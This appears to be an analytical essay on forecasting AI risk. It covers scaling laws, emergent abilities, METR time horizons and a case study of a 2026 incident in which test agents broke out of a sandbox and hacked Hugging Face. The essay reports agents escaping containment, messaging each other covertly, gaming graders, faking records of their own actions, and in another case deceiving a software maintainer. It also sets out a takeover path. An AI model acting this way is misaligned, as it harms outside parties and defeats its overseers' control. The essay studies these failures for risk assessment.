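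Loss also doesn't measure what developers add after pretraining. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits a line to OpenAI's figures and finds that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. At that rate, it fell by only about 0.05 between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that the length of programming task OpenAI's models could complete half the time rose from 4 minutes to 3 hours over the same period. Much of that gain presumably came from the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining, in which developers reward a model for correct answers.

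Even the forecast of loss depends on what developers do. Loss has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times as fast as before. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. A scaling law is compatible with both rates because it relates loss to computation and data, but does not predict how much of either a company will buy or what better methods its researchers will find.

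### The dispute over sudden abilities

A developer could foresee a dangerous skill if skills improved smoothly as loss fell. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) casts doubt on whether they do. It calls an ability emergent if models do no better than chance up to a certain size and far better beyond it. Multi-step reasoning is a common example. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of later research, concludes that such abilities are hard to predict by extrapolating from smaller models.

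Wei and colleagues considered whether the jumps came from marking answers only as right or wrong. They rescored three tasks with measures that give partial credit, and the jumps remained.

In 2023, however, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that the jumps might be a mirage. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises their case that all-or-nothing measures show sharp jumps while the probabilities a model gives to individual tokens improve smoothly. The effect is easy to reproduce. Suppose a task has several parts, and the model must get all of them right and succeeds at each independently.

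| Success at each part | All of 10 parts right | All of 32 parts right |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.8% | 0.001% |
| 80% | 11% | 0.08% |
| 90% | 35% | 3.4% |
| 95% | 60% | 19% |
| 98% | 82% | 52% |

A researcher who plotted only the last column would see almost nothing and then a sudden ability, although the first column rose steadily.

Du and colleagues replied in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) that a smooth measure can improve even when a model has learned nothing. One measure they criticised was the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in a model's probabilities, so lower is better. Suppose multiple-choice questions have four options, each correct equally often. A model that always assigns 70 per cent to the first option and 10 per cent to each of the others has an average score of 1.02. A model that always assigns 25 per cent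 to every option averages 0.75, which is better, but neither model can tell which answer is right.

Du and colleagues then compared abilities with loss instead of model size and found that some appear only once loss falls below a threshold, even with continuous measures of performance. Others doubt that the abilities are new. According to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), Lu and colleagues attribute them to a mixture of memory, linguistic knowledge and learning from examples in the prompt. Like Du's account, Pachocki's 2026 list ties abilities to levels of loss, but researchers still work out which level goes with which ability in retrospect.

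For someone forecasting a harm, the all-or-nothing measure is often the right one. A criminal who completes 30 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, the AI Security Institute's simulated network, has not taken over the network. Schaeffer and his co-authors may be correct that the underlying skill improves smoothly, but the danger could still rise abruptly, as it does in the right-hand column between 90 and 98 per cent. To predict that rise, an analyst would need to know how many steps the attack has and how hard each one is, and no theory of language models contains those facts about the attack.

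### Matching demands with abilities

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the form of an engineering calculation, because it measures tasks and AI models on the same scales. Its starting point is that an average score doesn't show which questions a model will get right. A model that scores 79.8 per cent on a mathematics competition may fail an easy question and solve a hard one.

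Zhou and colleagues wrote 18 rubrics, each rating how much of one thing a question demands, from 0 (none) to 5+. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning or understanding other people's beliefs, five cover branches of knowledge, and two cover features such as length that make a question harder without requiring more skill. A puzzle about where a child will look for a marble that someone has moved might rate 4 for understanding beliefs and 0 for arithmetic. A language model applied all 18 rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks. Zhou and colleagues then ran 15 language models on the questions and gave each a profile of abilities on the same 18 scales.

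Comparing a model's abilities with a question's demands then predicts whether the model will answer correctly. If a model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model should fail, because the question demands 4 on the second scale and the model has only 2. Zhou and colleagues report that predictions from the ratings beat those from two less transparent methods, especially on tasks and benchmarks that were not in the predictor's training data. *Scales++* (2025) has since used 16 of the scales to choose smaller sets of test questions.

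Like a success criterion, the comparison of 2 with 4 sets a requirement against what is available. An analyst could try to rate each step of a ransomware attack this way and see which models meet every demand. But the unseen tasks in the study were other benchmarks with answers that could be marked, so they are weak evidence about success against a defended company. The scales do not cover staying hidden from a defender or handling cells without contaminating them. The rubrics also put every demand above a certain level into one top bracket, which is where the hardest steps toward a catastrophe probably belong. And they describe what the AI can do, not how well a novice can use it.

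### Extrapolating rare behaviour

AI has something like the time to collision that road engineers measure for one narrow kind of event, a model producing an output it should refuse. A model sent the same request many thousands of times may refuse almost always but occasionally comply. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls the share of harmful outputs the request's elicitation probability. This probability can be far too small for a single test to reveal, and it rises towards 1 as the safeguard weakens.

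Developers test hundreds or thousands of requests, but a released model may receive billions, so the worst request in service will be more dangerous than the worst one in testing. Jones and colleagues use extreme value theory to estimate how much more dangerous. They predict that for the most dangerous requests, −log p shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold, where p is the probability that a request elicits the harmful behavior. In a made-up case, the worst of 100 requests has a p of 1 in a million and the worst of 1,000 has a p of 1 in 10,000. −log p has shrunk by a third, so the predicted p for the worst of 10,000 requests is about 1 in 460.

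| Number of requests | −log p | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 0.000001 |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.002 |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 0.017 |

The last two rows are the forecast. The worst request would go from almost never working to working once in 60 tries, although nobody had yet seen it work.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had an AI write 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each of four Anthropic models, they fitted the trend to the ten highest scores in samples of 100 to 1,000 requests, then predicted the highest score among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72 per cent of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the 28 per cent that missed by more than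 a factor of ten must have missed by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude. The forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler statistical method.

This is a prediction with a known error rate, and it could supply the probability that an attacker gets past the developer's safeguards, which Murray and colleagues left out of their cyberattack models. But it assumes that requests after release come from the same distribution as requests in testing. Jones and colleagues considered attackers who do not adapt, whereas a real attacker who finds a request that partly works will improve it. The method also needs a named behaviour and a finished model, so it can't show which behaviours to look for or what the next model will be able to do. An attacker who gets a harmful answer would also still have much to do before having a weapon.

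### METR's time horizon

Investors and forecasters pay more attention to a chart from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, than to any of this work. METR has software engineers attempt a set of programming tasks, records how long they take, and gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is how long the engineers take on tasks that the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. The chart shows that these horizons have grown exponentially for years.

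METR first estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months. After it revised its tasks in January 2026, the forum post *METR Time Horizons* put the new pace at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives four months. Forecasts depend heavily on which rate is used. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was 12 hours. From there, horizons would reach one working month, about 167 hours, in spring 2027 if they double every 3.6 months, and in spring 2028 if they double every seven.

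Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks. They point out that METR's calculation uses no release dates, so the exponential growth is a pattern in the results and not a consequence of the method. They also found that the time a task takes people is an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI models. Tasks that take people two minutes are almost as hard for the models as tasks that take 30, so raising a model's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. For 29 per cent of the tasks, METR had no usable human timings and used an expert's estimate.

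The measurements at the top of the chart are very uncertain. The 95 per cent interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, as Lee notes, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks and left few harder ones to measure it against. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software, by exploiting flaws in the test environment or using methods that the task ruled out.

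| How METR treats the cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | far outside the reliable range |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of at least 24, equivalent to a year and a half of progress if horizons double every four months. METR considers none of the figures robust. It relied partly on the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, so the trend influenced the measurement that should test it.

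The right row depends on the purpose. An employer who wants working software should count cheating as failure. An analyst worried about hacking might count some of it as success, because finding and exploiting flaws in a system is the skill in question. A nuclear analyst doesn't face this choice, because a pump that keeps the core covered counts as a success even if it does so in an unorthodox way.

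Length is also only one of the things that make work hard. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the company's agents succeed at 79 per cent of tasks that involve monitoring training runs, but at 25 per cent of those that involve writing code for running finished models. Epoch AI found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes longer and more open-ended tasks that METR staff added in November 2026. Newsroom America reports that in one of them the models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of the designs useful. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* stresses that none of the earlier tasks involved other agents and few punished mistakes, limits that METR had itself acknowledged. An attack on a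 defended network involves both an opponent and a penalty for mistakes.

### Regularities before theory

Someone who relies on the METR chart can reply that engineers have often worked from regularities they could not explain. Steam engines pumped water out of mines for a century before Sadi Carnot analysed, in 1824, what limits their efficiency. Gordon Moore saw the number of components on a chip doubling roughly every year and predicted that this would continue. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* recounts that his observation held up for more than 50 years. Nuclear engineers also rely on such regularities, including a diesel's failure rate, and some of their heat-transfer formulas contain constants fitted to experiments.

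The reply shows that AI does not need a deep theory before anyone can calculate anything. It is a weaker defence of long extrapolations. A diesel's failure rate is useful because next year's diesel is much like this year's, while people use the METR chart to predict models unlike any that exist. The pace of AI progress can also change because earlier models may help build later ones, whereas the heat from a shut-down core does not depend on how good the previous reactor was. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI itself.

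Moore's law forecast the number of components on a chip, but even someone who knew it perfectly in 1975 could not have used it to calculate when computers would beat a chess champion. Loss, elicitation probabilities and time horizons are similar quantities. An analyst can use each to forecast one input to a threat model, such as how reliably next year's models will write a working program or how often they will comply with a forbidden request.

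A theory of AI capability could not by itself show whether that input suffices for a harm, because it would not cover how much the harm requires. Reactor engineers can calculate both the heat a pump removes and the heat the core produces. In an AI-assisted attack, the equivalent of the core's heat is the skill the attack requires from the AI, given what the attacker already knows and how well the target defends itself. Even a theory that forecast every skill of every future model would not give that number. Researchers would still have to measure it for each step of the attack, separately from the AI's capability, and measure it again when the defenses changed.

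## Scoring an AI incident: the Hugging Face breach of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a copy of a model that works through a task over many steps, using tools such as a command line. OpenAI and a group of outside investigators both published detailed reports on 26 August, so the breach is a good case for trying the NRC's scoring procedure.

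### The breach

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. To measure the models' full ability, the company had switched off the safeguards it uses in its products. It relied instead on a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. OpenAI traces most of the activity to a research model it never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which it sells, played a smaller part.

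The agents found weaknesses in software that supported the sandbox, and they reached the internet on 8 July. From 11 to 13 July they used login credentials that other people had left exposed, and flaws in Hugging Face's systems, to run commands on its servers and copy private data. They went from one compromised server process to administrator-level access on several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July. OpenAI did not connect the attack with its own tests until 20 July.

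METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers the week of the attack. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had discovered a way to leave one another messages, and that about 700 of these later joined the attack. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of them impossible tasks. These agents looked for a way to fool the program that marked their work, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how it worked.

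### Three possible end states

An NRC analyst would first mark the failed safeguards as failed, which is easy enough here. The sandbox and the separation between agents both failed, and nobody at OpenAI recognised the attack while it was happening. But the analyst also needs to choose an end state, and three reasonable choices give three different kinds of answer.

| End state | What happened | Score |
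|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a third party | The agents got in | 1 |
| Developers unable to stop the agents | OpenAI shut the models down between 20 and 29 July | An estimate that rests on guesses about untested steps |
| Large-scale damage | None | Undefined |

If the end state is unauthorised access, the breach is an accident rather than a precursor, and the NRC would leave it off its list, as it does Three Mile Island. A score of 1 also can't distinguish the breach from much smaller events. On 26 May, in an unrelated training run, other OpenAI agents had already used exposed credentials to create files on Hugging Face's site. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that had to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website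 and filed 20 incomplete visa applications over May and August. An analyst who counts any unsanctioned use of an outsider's system would score all three events at 1.

Being unable to stop the agents is closer to what people fear. The 2026 International AI Safety Report (quoted in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, 2026) defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". The breach fell well short of that. OpenAI stopped the benchmark on 20 July and reported that it had shut down all work with the research model's family by 23 July, although it found one more version on 29 July.

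To score how close the breach came to a worse outcome, an analyst has to know what ended it. METR found that a large share of the agents' runs stopped at the same time, early on 12 July, but could not say why. Hugging Face cut off access the next day. OpenAI's monitoring did not help end the breach, because the alert that led the company to the agents came on 19 July. The analyst would also have to estimate how often similar breaches would end as luckily, and there is no record of how often any of these safeguards fails.

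Suppose an analyst splits the path to losing control into three steps: the agents try to keep running somewhere their developer can't see, they succeed before anyone notices, and the developer then fails to find every copy. An analyst impressed by how little the agents tried to hide from people might put the chances at 0.01, 0.1 and 0.1, for a score of 10⁻⁴. Another, impressed by how long they went unnoticed, might choose 0.3, 0.5 and 0.5, for a score of 0.075, 750 times higher. Oak Ridge and INPO once differed by about as much over Rancho Seco, but they were arguing about equipment that somebody could inspect. Whether agents would try to keep running depends on the model's dispositions, and METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the questions of whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances and how well the safeguards had worked.

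The available evidence can support either analyst. Whenever METR's investigators saw agents reason about tampering with their records, the agents were trying to fool the automated grader, not a human. Yet about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained faked records of what an agent had done. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to a shared service. So some of what the earlier agents gained was still usable after they had stopped, although nobody has shown that any agent planned this.

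One of the investigators has published something like a score. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) wrote that, compared with the cheating known from six months earlier, the incident "feels like it's more than 50% of the way" to an AI takeover. On the remaining path she described, agents set up a hidden operation inside an AI company, draw newer and more capable models into it, and weaken the company's monitoring. Meanwhile, the company hands more of its work to those models, until the hidden group controls the development of AI that governments and armies depend on. Cotra presented this as a personal view. Her figure estimates distance along the path, not the probability of a takeover, so the incident could be halfway there even if the chance of completing the rest were tiny. Similarly, an AI that averages 16 of 32 steps in a simulated attack may never finish one.

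There is no agreed path from this incident to large-scale damage. If that means California's figures of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, an analyst would have to work out how agents trying to fool a grading program could lead to it. Tampered files might spread from Hugging Face to the many companies that use it, or criminals might pick up the stolen credentials. Two analysts would probably list different sequences, so their probabilities would not be estimates of the same thing. A forecaster can still state a degree of belief, which may be useful, but nobody else could calculate how much repairing the sandbox would change it.

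### How current rules sort AI incidents

Legislators and agencies have had to classify AI incidents without scores, and most have done so by the harm that has already happened. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) compares several of their definitions. Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents but not near misses. Companies have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious incidents.

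California's Senate Bill 53 defines a "critical safety incident" mainly by its results, such as a loss of control that causes death or injury. New York has adopted the same definition, after dropping an earlier draft that required 100 people killed or seriously injured, or a billion dollars in damage. One of California's categories requires no victim and covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Judging that increase would require something like a ΔCDP, but the law gives no way to calculate one. Since the Hugging Face breach injured nobody, only this category could apply, and lawyers could argue over whether fooling an automated grader is enough.

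In October 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and two federal security agencies issued voluntary guidance that takes a different approach. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the guidance defines a control incident as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits an operator has set. An event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company, but not if an attacker tricked the agent into acting. A control near-miss is an event that created a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of a control incident.

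The agencies have in effect chosen boundary crossing as their end state. This is sensible because an operator can establish whether an agent crossed a boundary without predicting what would have followed. But a near miss defined this way is close to a control incident and may be far from a catastrophe. The guidance also gives no numbers, so each company must decide for itself what is "significant" and "reasonably foreseeable".

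| Scheme | What it uses | The Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Realised harm | Probably outside, since OpenAI was only testing the models |
| California and New York | Mostly realised harm | Arguable |
| American federal guidance | A crossed boundary, or nearly | A control incident |
| OECD | Harm, with potential harm in a separate category | An incident, if the loss of private data counts as harm |
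| MIT's tracker | Realised harm, on five levels | Low for most types of harm |

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) separates incidents, in which harm occurred, from hazards, which could plausibly lead to harm. OECD's *Name it to tame it* says that defining an incident first requires defining the types and severity of harm. The hazard category reflects closeness to harm but doesn't grade it, so an agent's failed attempt to open a forbidden web page and a near-catastrophe could both be hazards.

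MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* does distinguish degrees of harm. A language model reads reports from a public database of AI incidents and rates each for 13 types of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. The negligible rating includes incidents with no reported harm of that type, so a near miss gets the same rating as a non-event.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) grades loss of control as deviation, bounded loss of control or strict loss of control, depending on how severely it affects people and how hard it is to interrupt. This is the nearest thing to a scale for the events that worry Cotra, but it does not give the chance that a deviation would have become something worse.

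A common official scale still looks some way off. The October guidance recommends severity scoring, and ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, which covers a November 2026 report, lists consistent terms for classifying incidents among the topics that participants raised at a NIST workshop. Researchers have also called for counting near misses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws lessons for AI from incident reporting in nine safety-critical industries and examines near-miss reporting among other features.

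### What developers and regulators lose

The NRC uses its plant models for several jobs, and the breach shows how well people can do each of them without one.

Screening suffers least. OpenAI's staff had several chances to catch the problem early:

- On 26 May agents reached the internet, and at about that time an internal team noticed both this and the agents' messages to one another.
- On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to the benchmark, and on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.
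- On 5 July responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of a shared service. They closed the holes they knew about, and the tests resumed on 7 July.

Agents were back on the internet within about a day. Axios reported these missed signals in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and OpenAI accepts that some of them could have triggered an earlier response.

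The NRC's screeners send on for further review any loss of one train of a listed safety system, even if nothing came of it. A rule requiring review of any isolation failure would have caught the events of May without a risk model. OpenAI has since adopted a stricter rule for its most severe alerts, under which staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. But the company will have trouble telling whether this rule is too strict or too loose, because it can't check the rule against calculated scores the way the NRC checked its early criteria.

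Ranking the breach against other incidents is much harder. In the same month, the UK's AI Security Institute gave agents a cybersecurity challenge with access to the open internet. According to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, one agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. The Hugging Face breach is clearly worse by damage or by the number of agents. Someone who worries most about AI deceiving people might still rank the British case higher, because METR found no comparable attempt to deceive a human in the Hugging Face breach.

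OpenAI's report contains another candidate. On 19 July agents gained administrator control of part of the company's cloud systems and access to credentials for several others. Nobody outside the company was harmed, so this incident would rank below the Hugging Face break-in by harm. But if the end state is that developers can't stop the agents, control of the developer's own computers may matter more than control of someone else's. Without probabilities, the ranking of the two incidents depends on which end state the reader has in mind.

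Nuclear analysts combine overlapping failures by entering them all in a risk model at once. OpenAI attributes the breach to an unexpected combination of impossible tasks, models that rarely gave up, and messages from other agents that drew them away from their goal. Some of these effects are measurable. The 898 tasks included 198 (22 per cent) that no model had solved, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one that a model had solved. OpenAI can also compare how often agents attack infrastructure with and without the instructions its products carry, and in an early test the instructions could reduce the rate more than 100-fold. But it has no risk model in which to combine these figures with the missed alerts and the disabled safeguards.

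Reporting rules can make this worse by assuming that each incident has one cause. In *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) objected that the draft guidelines for Article 73 focused on a single agent and a single occurrence. When hundreds of agents find a shared message board and join in, their failures are related, so they can't be counted as one failure or as 700 independent ones.

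Incident counts can't easily show a trend. The Loss of Control Observatory collects users' posts on X about AI systems that disobey or deceive them. It recorded more than 300 cases in July 2026, nearly twice as many as in June, according to *AI sve češće ignorira naredbe i zaobilazi zaštitu*, a report on the Croatian news site Dalmacija Danas that cites the Guardian. The rise could mean more misbehaviour, more people using agents, or more readiness to report, as with pilots after the 757 crashes. Santoro (2026) points out in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* that nobody can tell these explanations apart without a count of the opportunities for harm.

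Even for one incident, the share of agents involved depends on which agents are counted. About 58 per cent of the agents on the message board joined the attack, but METR says that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the share of all agents was below 4 per cent. Counts of disclosed incidents also vary. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar article by a security executive, reports about 30 accounts of unauthorised actions that four AI companies disclosed between July and October, and puts the likely total above 80.

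Developers can set thresholds for action without a risk model, but the thresholds have to be based on something other than risk. OpenAI is writing triggers based on behaviour, such as an agent trying to get round a boundary or coordinating with other agents without permission. These would work like a nuclear plant's operating limits, but there is no way to decide how much response each trigger deserves. The NRC records an event at 10⁻⁶ and reports it to Congress at 10⁻³. By contrast, Hoefer reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, said in October 2026 that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. That broad instruction doesn't specify which incidents are too small to matter.

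Any threshold also works only if somebody notices the event. One of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, and the company did not discover it for 72 days.

The last job is correcting the model. When an insulator broke at the Byron plant, analysts could see which branch their event trees lacked and add it. The breach changed people's minds. OpenAI now advises organisations not to assume that sophisticated attacks need constant human direction. Cotra lists five things she had wrong before the investigation, including the number of agents involved, their reason for attacking, and their willingness to fail their own tasks to help others. Her list is useful because it compares the findings with what she had expected. But few companies or researchers had written down how likely they thought such an event was, so there are few earlier estimates to compare with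 the breach, and no rule for how far to revise expectations about the next one.

### Modelling one contained deployment

Much of this difficulty comes from scoring the breach by its risk to society as a whole. A developer can instead ask how likely agents are to get out of one particular sandbox. The end state is then escape, meaning that an agent acts on an outside system before anybody stops it. The engineers who built the sandbox know what barriers it has and can test each one. Like core damage, escape comes before most of the harms people worry about. For agents under test, a risk model of sandbox escape is the best answer to the claim that AI has no system risk model.

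The British tests supply a first entry for such a model. They give a rough estimate of how often the initiating event occurs, which is an agent under test going beyond its instructions. The AI Security Institute reported 19 unauthorised real-world actions across 10 of 122 runs. That is about 8 per cent of runs, and the 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, roughly 4 to 15 per cent, because there were so few runs. The institute had allowed internet access and reduced some safeguards, so the figure does not apply to ordinary products.

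The same tests provide little evidence about the barriers, because the most important one was deliberately left out. Investigators found no harm from the 19 actions, but that result is compatible with a chance of harm of up to about 15 per cent per action. If actions within the same run always have the same outcome, there are only ten independent cases and the limit rises to about 26 per cent. The institute has since added layers of network isolation and live monitoring, and has acknowledged that no single layer is enough.

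As an invented example, suppose a developer carries out 10,000 runs and agents try to escape the sandbox in 8 per cent of them, or 800. The sandbox fails to hold an agent 1 time in 100, and a separate control on network traffic fails at the same rate. Staff who watch the alerts fail to stop an agent 1 time in 10.

| Assumption | Result for 10,000 runs |
|---|---|
| The three barriers fail independently | 0.008 escapes |
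| In 1 attempt in 1,000, the agent is capable enough to defeat all three | 0.8 escapes |
| Agents pass on whatever they discover | Sandbox and network control each almost certain to fail |

In the first row, an attempt succeeds with probability 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.1, or 10⁻⁵. The second row adds a rare shared cause, as with the toy plant's two diesel generators, which raises the expected number of escapes about 100-fold. Here the shared cause is the agent's skill. An agent that can find an unknown flaw in one piece of security software can probably find one in the next, so adding barriers of the same kind helps less than it seems to. The score of an incident rises by a similar factor. If staff discover that the sandbox has failed, the chance of escape is 0.001 with independent barriers and about 0.09 with the shared cause.

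For the last row, suppose that any agent that gets past a barrier tells the others how. All 800 attempts then count against each barrier, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or 99.97 per cent. That leaves only monitoring, and with so many attempts an alert is very likely, so the outcome depends on how people respond to it. This is close to what happened at OpenAI, where agents passed techniques and credentials to one another, and staff responded to the alert of 27 June by letting the run continue.

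In response, OpenAI calls for several overlapping, independent controls to prevent, detect and limit an attack, and it plans to attack its own defences regularly with its models. These tests would give barriers a failure record somewhat like a diesel generator's. But how often a sandbox fails depends on which model is inside it, so a test with this year's model may greatly overstate how well the sandbox will hold next year's, a problem diesel tests don't have. OpenAI also warns that models may attack the control systems themselves, in which case prevention and detection could fail together.

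A risk model of AI escapes would be easier to check against the record than a nuclear one, because escapes have been fairly common and core damage is very rare. According to a TechRadar article, about half of the incidents it discusses reached an outside party. A developer that predicts 0.008 escapes in 10,000 runs and then has two knows that its risk model is wrong. Companies know how many runs they carry out, so they could also publish the denominators that Santoro finds missing elsewhere. The check would have to start again with each much more capable AI model, which at the present pace may leave little time to collect data.

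The scope is narrow, however. Many commercial agents need internet access for their work, so they have no sandbox to escape from. A model that stops at escape also does not cover the other two end states. It could show that the July breach was likely, given the barriers OpenAI had, but not how much further the agents might have gone.

Developers who don't trust the probabilities could still write the model down as a safety case. This is a structured argument, with evidence for each claim, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. British regulators have long required safety cases for nuclear sites and offshore oil platforms. The October guidance calls for a similar structured risk assessment before each training run or evaluation, with leaders deciding whether it may start or resume. A safety case for ExploitGym would have included the claim that the agents could not communicate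 with each other. The first note between agents on 12 May contradicted that claim, so the company would have had to stop or show that the rest of the argument held without it. This kind of precursor analysis doesn't require a probability, and for a single sandbox it would serve much the same purpose as screening and thresholds do for a plant.

It would work only if the people responsible for the argument heard about the note. When OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July, the leaders in charge of detecting and responding to incidents did not yet understand that agents had been exchanging messages, or why that mattered. A safety case they revised that week would probably still have claimed that the agents were isolated from one another.
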